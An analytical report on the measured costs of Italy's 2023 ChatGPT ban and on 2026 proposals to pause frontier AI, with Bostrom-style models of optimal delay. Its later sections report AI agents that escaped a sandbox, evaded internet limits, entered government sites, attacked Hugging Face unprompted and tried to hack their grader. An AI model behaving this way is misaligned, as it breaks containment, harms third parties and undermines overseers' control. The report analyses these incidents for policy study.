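output = the developer's usual level + the day's effect in every country + β × (1 for Italians during the ban, 0 otherwise) + error

Here β is the effect of the ban, −2 in the example. Italians can be more or less productive than the French, but the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, warns that the countries may have different mixes of developers, which could bias the result. For instance, if Italy had a larger share of students, and students stop coding earlier before Easter, the estimate of β would include the effect of their holiday.

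The comparison also assumes that Italians lost access to ChatGPT, but some kept it by other routes. If a quarter of the Italian developers in the example did so, a fall of 2 across all of them would mean a fall of about 2.7 among those who lost access. However, developers who spent a morning trying to regain access lost time because of the ban, even if ChatGPT was of little use to them.

### Software developers

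In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow 8,193 users. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. Their preferred measure of output was whether a user published a release (a version of a program that other people can install) on a given day.

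Users who listed an organisation, such as an employer, on their profiles had an average 2.4% chance of a release each day. On the first two working days of the ban, that chance fell by an estimated 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries. The paper's abstract describes this as a fall of around 50% in the output of Italian developers. Over the next three working days, the estimated effect was close to zero.

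The 50% figure is based on very few releases. About 965 of the Italian users listed an organisation. At the average rate, they would have published releases about 46 times in two days, and the estimate implies about 23 fewer. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

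It is also hard to believe that the halving of releases measures ChatGPT's usefulness, because half of all releases would have had to depend on a four-month-old chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost time trying to get around the ban. If so, the estimate mostly reflects a sudden disruption and is a poor guide to how much work developers would lose if they stopped using ChatGPT for good.

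A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before the ban and four after it began. The main measure was now whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as adding code or reviewing someone else's. The study also recorded whether users closed an "issue" (a reported bug or a request for a change).

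| Developers | Average chance of output in a day | Effect of the ban (percentage points) | Average chance of closing an issue in a day | Effect of the ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 (not significant) | 1.4% | −0.5 |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 | 0.9% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 (not significant) | 2.0% | −0.8 |

The study found no clear change in output for developers as a whole. The margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance of doing some work on a given day, so the study rules out a collapse but not a modest loss. Experienced developers closed fewer issues, a task Kreitmeir and Raschky regard as fairly routine. Less experienced developers became more productive, and project maintainers accepted more of their proposed changes.

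Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners faulty code whose errors they could not spot. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If this explanation is right, losing access stopped beginners from wasting time on bad answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction, though this would not explain why only beginners benefited.

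The result for beginners is only suggestive. The increase in output in the table passes only a loose test of significance, although the increase in accepted changes is much clearer. The improvement was largest in the first days and then shrank. The study also counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which would include a veteran programmer who joined the site late. In the result's favour, no similar pattern appeared when the analysis assumed that the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter in 2022.

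### Share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues measured investors' reactions instead of workers' output. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others of similar size and profitability in the same industry, from elsewhere in the European Union and Britain. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI, because it could help with many of their employees' tasks.

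During the ban, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value in relative terms. They did about 4 percentage points worse than less exposed Italian companies, while exposed companies in the rest of Europe did 4.7 points better than less exposed ones. The 9% figure is the difference between these two gaps, 8.7 points, so more than half of the apparent loss is a gain that exposed companies made elsewhere and Italian ones missed.

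The authors tested several other explanations for the result. Regulators in France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations in April, which might have depressed share prices in the comparison group, but the result was similar when the comparison group included only British companies. The result did not appear when the authors repeated the test around unrelated bad news, when the rating agency Moody's worsened its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022.

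But the Italian stock market did not move significantly. A relative loss of 9% can arise because exposed companies lost value, because their competitors gained it, or both. Bertomeu and colleagues found that small and young companies did worse than large and old ones, and suggested that the ban had protected established companies from rivals who were using ChatGPT to catch up. They warned that nobody can estimate precisely how a whole market would have performed without the ban. The share prices therefore can't be converted into a cost for the Italian economy.

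The fall is also too large for the lost month to explain. A company worth fifteen times its yearly profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Share prices of exposed companies also did not noticeably rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues think investors may have remained worried about future regulation. That is plausible, but then the 9% measures what investors feared Italy would do next. An unrelated change in the prospects of a few large Italian companies could also produce the same pattern, because the calculation gives bigger companies more weight.

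The same working paper also compares financial analysts, which is more convincing evidence. Analysts based in Italy became less likely to issue profit forecasts for Italian companies than analysts based abroad who followed the same companies. News about a company reaches both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. The later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on this kind of evidence, and its abstract does not mention the 9%. It found that the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports suggested they had used AI, and that forecasts became less accurate.

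### Benefits and later effects

Bertomeu told Savat (2023, *A cautionary tale*) that regulators should base such decisions on careful cost-benefit analysis and public consultation. His data cover only part of the harm the ban caused. Nobody has estimated how much harm to privacy it prevented, and comparing Italy with other countries would be a poor way to do so. The ban came too late to prevent the breach of 20 March, and OpenAI had already fixed the fault. The main benefit of the ban may have been the concessions OpenAI made to get it lifted. The Garante announced that these gave more rights to people across Europe. If French users received the same protection as Italian users, a study comparing the two countries would find no benefit, even if the benefit was large.

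The estimates also apply to one product at an early stage. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the ban, so many developers could use it instead. Blocking such substitutes too would probably have reduced output more. So would banning a tool that companies had relied on for years. In March 2023 people still remembered how to work without ChatGPT, but a company that had since reorganised its staff around AI could not go back so easily.

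A few days of data also cannot show what a long ban would do. Developers might find other tools and recover completely, or Italian companies might gradually fall behind foreign competitors. Beginners who had to solve problems themselves might become better programmers, but that would take months to show. The Garante lifted the ban before any of this could happen.

Researchers could measure some effects of the Italian ban because it was local and brief. It removed a product that people were already using, so there were records of their work from the week before. Neighbouring countries kept the product, and little else had time to change. A worldwide pause on developing more capable models would have none of these advantages. Researchers would have no unaffected country to compare with, and no records of people working with the paused models, because those models would not have been built.

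The most important effects of such a pause might also be too slow for studies like these to detect. Half a percentage point of yearly economic growth compounds into a large difference over fifty years but amounts to less than a hundredth of one percent over four working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of 36,000 developers could have missed a change a hundred times larger.

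## Proposals to pause frontier AI, and the company pauses of 2026

The idea of pausing frontier AI became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the letter came too early, because the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But in September 2026 he called for slower progress himself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

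### From waiting periods to a worldwide halt

Amodei wants companies to slow down but not to stop. He favours a system of checkpoints in which, as NDTV Profit describes it, the developer of a model that reached a set level of capability would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. On 30 November he added details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed an American law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and "embedded evaluators" working inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

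The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Companies already use AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data, but he fears a later stage in which models build their own successors and no human understands what they are doing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to examine each new model before it is used this way.

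OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later. In it, the company calls for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for proof of adequate safeguards before models pass each new threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, as Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports. The essay does not propose anyone to enforce the limits.

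The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants a real pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for halting AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume work, but as slowly as they could without losing.

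Other proposals would stop progress for much longer. One is a ten-year halt that relies on "hardwired" chips, which can run existing models but can't train new ones. Another is a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that the treaty aims purely at halting progress and assumes support from both the United States and China. Governments would introduce it in stages and would have to find and monitor existing AI chips. The halt might last for decades.

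Some advocates want governments to prepare for a halt before deciding whether to have one. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian members of parliament that countries need to be able to agree to stop, and to check that others have stopped, so that halting is an option (openparliament.ca).

None of these proposals is law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled in the United States but might move after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

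### What a delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. A two-year delay would lead to more deaths than the higher of Lang's two estimates for the nuclear reactors that utilities never built. A delay would also postpone any economic growth that AI would add, and poor countries would probably be hurt most by the wait.

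This may be the largest claim anyone has made about the benefits lost by blocking a technology, but it depends heavily on a forecast by a man who sells AI. New drugs still have to be tested on patients, and AI can shorten those trials only so far. If AI would deliver the same cures in thirty years instead of ten, a one-year pause would still delay them by a year, but medicine would have had longer to find some of them without advanced AI.

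Opponents also fear that researchers might leave the field and investors might cancel data centres, which would make progress slower and more expensive after the pause than before it, as happened with American nuclear reactors. Other opponents instead expect a sudden jump in progress, because chips and training methods would keep improving during the pause and companies would use all the improvements at once when it ended. Carlsmith lists this "overhang" among the possible harms, because society would have had no chance to adapt gradually.

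The more one of these fears comes true, the less the other does. If companies made up ten of twelve lost months soon after restarting, later benefits would reach patients only about two months late, but everyone would face a sudden jump in what AI can do. If the field had lost momentum, there would be little or no jump, but the cures would be more than a year late. A critic who adds the full harm of a permanent slowdown to the full danger of a sudden jump is combining two outcomes that would not happen together.

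Amodei also objects that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules that govern it, and that democracies should not waste their large advantage in computing power. The strongest version of the argument is that an authoritarian government could use AI to gain military and economic dominance that no later policy could undo. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, thinks some advocates of a pause have been too reluctant to admit this danger.

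One objection to a pause is that the American lead over China is short. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that the objection seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone who matters would be desirable. If Amodei thinks it would, he disagrees with the advocates of a pause only about whether such a pause is possible. Otherwise, his case would have to depend on the cures lost to a pause and on his belief that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

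### Why rivals might slow down too

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that the right choice for America or China may depend on what each expects of the other. In the example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if only America races to build superintelligence, 60% if China builds it first and 10% if both go slowly. To complete the example, suppose that American leaders value a surviving world at 100 if America leads it, 20 if China leads it and 60 if the two share it. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win.

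| Expected value to America | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America goes slowly | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| America races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 29 |

(The last figure is the average of 50 and 8.)

America does best by doing whatever China does. If Chinese leaders have similar preferences, both countries will be content to go slowly as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. In such a game, an American pause could make a Chinese pause more likely, as Lifland hopes. A government that announces its rival will never cooperate may also cause the rival not to cooperate.

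The result depends on both sides believing in the danger. Leaders who put the risk of extinction at 1% in every case would value racing alone at 99 and mutual restraint at 59, so they would race whatever the other side did. Carlsmith accepts that some governments may think this way. The numbers also leave out cheating, which is harder to detect when it involves research instead of large data centres.

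Visible restraint could also reassure rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if other countries see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may be more likely to take extreme action to prevent it. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A country could in principle show restraint in how it uses AI without delaying development, but a rival that doubts its promises may find a halted training programme easier to believe.

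### What a delay could buy

The main argument that a pause would avert disaster is that it could stop people from losing control of AI, which might lead to human extinction. Safety research takes time, and if companies build each new level of AI before anyone knows how to control it, a single failure could be irreversible. Carlsmith complains that people who accept this danger but reject any pause are in effect planning to die in the cases where survival requires one. If the danger is real, the lives saved would include everyone now alive and everyone who would have been born later.

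Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on making models behave as intended would greatly reduce the risk. He would use the time to improve security and testing, and to study what happens inside the models. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. He thinks the American lead is too short for that, so international cooperation is probably necessary. They disagree partly about how fast safety research would progress, which no one has measured.

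A simple rule shows how fast it would have to go. Another year of delay is worthwhile if

fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe during the year > other risks that people run by waiting

Carlsmith estimates that people alive today have, on average, about a 0.75% chance each year of dying before safe superintelligence could have saved them. For humanity as a whole, he uses 0.1% a year, a rough allowance for disasters such as nuclear war. To be worthwhile, a year's delay therefore has to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy at first, when researchers could make the simplest improvements, but perhaps not if the pause lasted decades. The calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all the other risks, which favours going ahead, and that everyone would obey a well-run pause, which favours delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom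 has modelled the same trade-off in more detail.

Some illegal AI development would probably continue during a real pause. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, an illegal project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A project with a hundredth of the computing power would need about four and a half years. Given the estimate's margin of error, each halving could take from five to fourteen months, so the second project could need anywhere from under three years to almost eight. Research would also slow down if fewer people worked on it. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, and thinks those years would be the most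 useful for safety research.

Enforcing a pause could itself be dangerous. To rule out secret research, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls extremely scary. Countries might merge their AI work into a single project, or one country might use military power to impose the rules on the others. Whoever controlled such a system could abuse it. These worries apply much less to ordinary national regulation, since an agency can approve aircraft without building or owning any.

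The Substack essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a different objection, that pauses use the available time at the wrong moment. Safety researchers may learn more from a month with a highly capable model than from a year with a weak one. The essay argues instead for limits on the computing power companies can use for AI research, which could be tightened as models approach dangerous levels. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter for the same reason. But this reasoning assumes that people will recognise the critical moment and can act before it passes. Lifland wants to pause now partly because negotiations take time.

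### Looking for the missing future

Unlike a worldwide pause, a pause in one country would leave other countries for comparison, but the comparison would be unreliable. Suppose America stops while it is nine months ahead of China. If Chinese companies continue at the same speed, they will catch up in nine months. If half of their progress came from copying American advances, they will take eighteen months. An observer might then conclude that China was never a serious rival, although the pause itself slowed its companies down. Chinese companies might instead speed up because they see a chance to win. In either case, their progress during the pause would not show how far they would have got without it.

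Before-and-after data are no easier to interpret, because AI progress has not been steady. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points on a test one year, 20 the next, and 20 again in the year after a pause. Someone who expected another 20-point gain will conclude that the pause had no effect, while someone who expected the rate to double again will conclude that it set the company back half a year.

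With a model, forecasters can at least state their assumptions. Lifland used one to estimate how long Amodei's measures would delay both the full automation of AI research and the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
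| 14-day wait, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The delay to white-collar work is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. But companies would never have to stop work, since their staff could keep using slightly older models.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, counted in generations instead. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's series of models, between the takeoff of self-improvement and AI reaching a critical level. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during the waits. He compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger is close and there is no way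 to detect it, but Amodei thinks researchers can learn where it is by studying current models.

Lifland's model is useful for comparing one measure with another, because the same assumptions apply to both. It is weaker evidence about how long a delay would actually be. Atmospheric scientists could test their ozone model against decades of measurements, but no one has yet watched AI automate its own development. The model estimates only delay, so someone still has to judge how much safer each extra month would make the world.

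That leaves expert judgement, and the experts disagree about the central question. Several also have an interest in the answer. Amodei runs a company that a strict pause would hurt, and groups that campaign for a pause have built their reputations on warning about the danger. Averaging their opinions would therefore not produce a neutral estimate, though having an interest doesn't make any of them wrong.

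### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work in the second half of 2026. These pauses might seem to offer the missing evidence, since they actually happened and one company could be compared with another.

| Company and date | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its newest models | Apparently over by September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear in early December |
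| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI acted in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed system meant to contain it. The company also moved resources into safety work. The September pause followed more security failures. Webtekno reports that an agent got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images, and that agents entered government websites without permission.

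Anthropic wanted its November delay to allow more time to protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment (how reliably the models act as people intend). It said that no incident had prompted the delay. It continued small-scale research and development during that time, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and held back the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

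The companies have published little about how much time they lost. OpenAI says only that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position. Amodei argues that six weeks is a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right. A pause can delay one Anthropic model by six weeks but barely slow the technology, because the company's researchers can keep improving their methods and its competitors have not stopped.

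Outsiders can't check the six weeks either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic also disclosed one to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, and a false statement could have brought legal trouble. But planned dates slip for many reasons. If a chip shortage would have delayed the training by four weeks anyway, the decision to pause added only two.

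Anthropic's share price is no better a guide to the cost of the delay. It rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day. Investors may also have welcomed the description in Amodei's essay of how Claude was helping the company to replace outside software.

The safety gained is even harder to estimate. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. These figures measure effort rather than safety. If Anthropic's systems had 20,000 flaws, it has fixed about 90% of them, but if they had 180,000, only about 10%. One serious flaw could also matter more than all the rest, and Anthropic would have made some of the repairs without a delay.

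Comparing the two companies doesn't solve these problems. They halted different kinds of work at different times, and they influence each other. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread through what he calls a "race to the top", and OpenAI did follow Anthropic in agreeing to admit embedded evaluators. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already told staff before that agreement that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. If one company's pause leads another to slow down, the difference between them will understate the pause's effect.

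Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. Before a pause, a company could give them its training schedule and a list of known security problems, and afterwards they could publish what had changed. At present the companies control most of the record. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting of Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have not given evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

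### What the 2026 incidents measure

The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage and hurt nobody. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

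The incident showed that many agents in one real setting would cooperate in an attack that nobody had ordered, which is stronger evidence than a thought experiment. It also showed that a leading company's containment had failed. The later breaches at OpenAI, and the less severe incidents that Amodei says occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere, make it harder to blame one careless team. But outsiders cannot calculate how often such incidents happen unless they know how many similar runs ended without trouble. Reports may also increase because companies are running more agents or watching them more closely.

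The incidents are much weaker evidence of how bad a future disaster would be. The ozone hole was an early stage of the damage scientists feared, and chemists could calculate how more chlorine would make it worse. There is no such calculation for AI. A more capable swarm might do far more harm, or the companies' repairs might work and prevent another attack. Amodei's forecast assumes that capability will rise while behaviour stays about as bad, which is possible, but the safety work is meant to improve that behaviour.

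How much the attack should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been even if AI development were fairly safe. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that development is heading for catastrophe, and that if it is, an attack like this was 90% likely by now. If she thinks the attack was 45% likely even on a safe path, because new software often fails in strange ways, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe should rise to about 18%. If she thinks it was only 5% likely on a safe path, her estimate should rise to about 67%. Two reasonable people can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same report. The incident is good evidence that companies need better containment before they run more capable agents, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe would follow without a long worldwide halt.

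### A pause that never ends and a release that cannot be undone

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance a temporary pause would become an indefinite ban in practice. It points to bans involving human genomes, which may never end unless they become impossible to enforce. An indefinite AI ban would turn a delay in cures into a permanent loss. Advocates add to this risk when they demand near-certain proof of safety before work can resume. Carlsmith thinks that standard is too high, because waiting also has risks. He doubts that humanity could avoid building superintelligence forever, since some people would get around any ban, but a ban could still last long enough to do great harm.

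Releasing a model can also be irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once someone has published or stolen the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Businesses may come to depend on a model so heavily that a government would hesitate to withdraw it even if it proved dangerous. If AI agents spread onto computers around the world, as Amodei fears, nobody might be able to switch them off.

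A release that goes badly is usually harder to undo than a short pause. A government that ends a pause after a month has lost a month, but it can't get stolen weights back. This supports short delays before irreversible steps, such as releasing weights. It supports a long halt less strongly, because each extra month makes restarting harder, as it did with Germany's reactors. AI companies could restart fairly easily if they kept their chips and staff busy with safety research. A halt that replaced ordinary chips with hardwired ones would be much harder to break in secret, but also slower to lift, since factories would have to make new training chips.

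Someone would also have to decide when the next model was safe enough to build. Carlsmith thinks this is manageable within one country, where companies could show their evidence to a regulator that keeps it secret from their competitors, as they do in other industries. It would be much harder for an international body, because its inspectors might leak methods between the United States and China. Governments that feared such leaks might refuse to share the evidence, and the pause would then continue until one of them broke it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be good. That would be easier to reverse than a global treaty, but it would leave rival countries free to continue.

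## Models of how long to delay advanced AI

No company has launched a superintelligence, so there is no data on how often a launch ends in disaster or how quickly safety research reduces the danger. A mathematical model can't supply these numbers, but it can show which of them determine how long a pause in AI development should last, and how much that length changes if one of them is wrong.

### Launching now or never

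Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation may kill her at once, but the disease will kill her if she refuses. About 170,000 people die every day, so he does not regard a world without superintelligence as a safe alternative.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live, which is roughly the world's life expectancy minus its median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If the launch has a chance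 x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, so a 1 in 35 chance of 1,400 years is worth as much as a certain 40. Bostrom thinks 1,400 is a cautious figure, since superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people. But the limit falls quickly if the medical benefits are smaller or less certain.

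| What survivors of the launch can expect | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% |

The 97% figure leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Bostrom acknowledges this, describing his paper as "leaving an analysis from the impersonal perspective for future work". The impersonal perspective counts future generations as well as existing people. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether computer minds could matter morally.

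An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. According to a footnote, the risk could more generally be the expected share of people the launch kills. On that reading, a launch that killed 96% of people and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years would satisfy the same inequality, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that trade, even if they accepted a gamble in which everyone faced the same odds.

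### A rule for when to stop waiting

Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how long that would be worth waiting for. Someone alive today benefits only if she is still alive at the launch and the launch does not kill her. Let m be the rate at which people die each year, p the current risk of a catastrophic launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. If the risk starts at p₀, her chance of living through a launch t years from now is

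e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Waiting a little longer reduces the risk by r × p. It also gives people more time to die of other causes, which costs m × (1 − p), because an earlier death makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

p = m ÷ (m + r)

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 1/40, or 0.025. The table shows how long people should wait if the risk starts at 50%.

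| Rate of safety progress (r) | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | None |
| 0.1 | 20% | 9.2 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.7 years |

The longest wait in the table is at the middle rate. At r = 0.01, a year of research would cut the risk only from 50% to 49.5%, and more people would die in that year than the research could be expected to save. At r = 0.5, research cuts the risk so fast that a few years are enough.

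The simplified rule ignores the value of the years that people live before the launch and the few deaths that continue after a successful one. Bostrom's formula includes both:

wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch and m₁ is the rate after it, 1/1,400. For the same three values of r, this gives waits of zero, 9.5 and 4.8 years, so the simplification changes the answer by less than four months. Bostrom's tables express safety progress as a yearly percentage cut in the risk. The waits below apply his formula to some of those percentages.

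| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

If safety research achieved nothing, an immediate launch would be the best choice under the formula even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average.

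Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5% a year makes these waits too short. Only about 0.75% of people die each year, the figure Carlsmith uses. Bostrom's rate spreads everyone's eventual death evenly over the coming decades, although most people now alive are too young to die soon. At 0.75% a year, the simplified rule gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9 when r is 0.1, and about 15 years instead of none when r is 0.01. The right wait is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But for a pause of a year or two, the lower rate is much more accurate.

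### The number nobody has measured

Researchers can correct the death rate using population statistics, but no such statistics exist for r. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger of a catastrophe. Researchers can test how often a model misbehaves before and after they change its training. But halving that rate may reduce the risk of catastrophe by more or less than half, especially if the model has learned to behave well only when tested.

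A rough estimate of r is enough for some decisions. With Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile if research reduces the risk by more than about 2.5% of its current level each year, from 50% to below 48.7% in the first year. With a starting risk of 10%, research has to reduce it by more than 20% of its current level each year. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can therefore support a delay even if they expect little from safety research, but someone who thinks the danger is moderate needs to believe that the research works well.

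Overestimating or underestimating r can lower people's chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If r is actually 0.5, people who launch at once have a 50% chance, when waiting less than five years would have given them 85%. If r is 0.01, people who wait nine years have a 43% chance, when launching at once would have given them 50%. In this example, launching too soon is much worse than waiting too long. That would matter to a regulator using minimax regret, a rule for keeping the worst possible mistake small.

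### What else changes the wait

Bostrom's later models add features that economists often include in such calculations. The table applies them one after another to a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| People value each later year 3% less than the one before | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
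| Also, people dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years |

Improving life after the launch has a limited effect on how long people would wait. Even if it were infinitely better, they would wait 3.6 years to improve their chance of reaching it. All of these changes together matter less than whether the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year.

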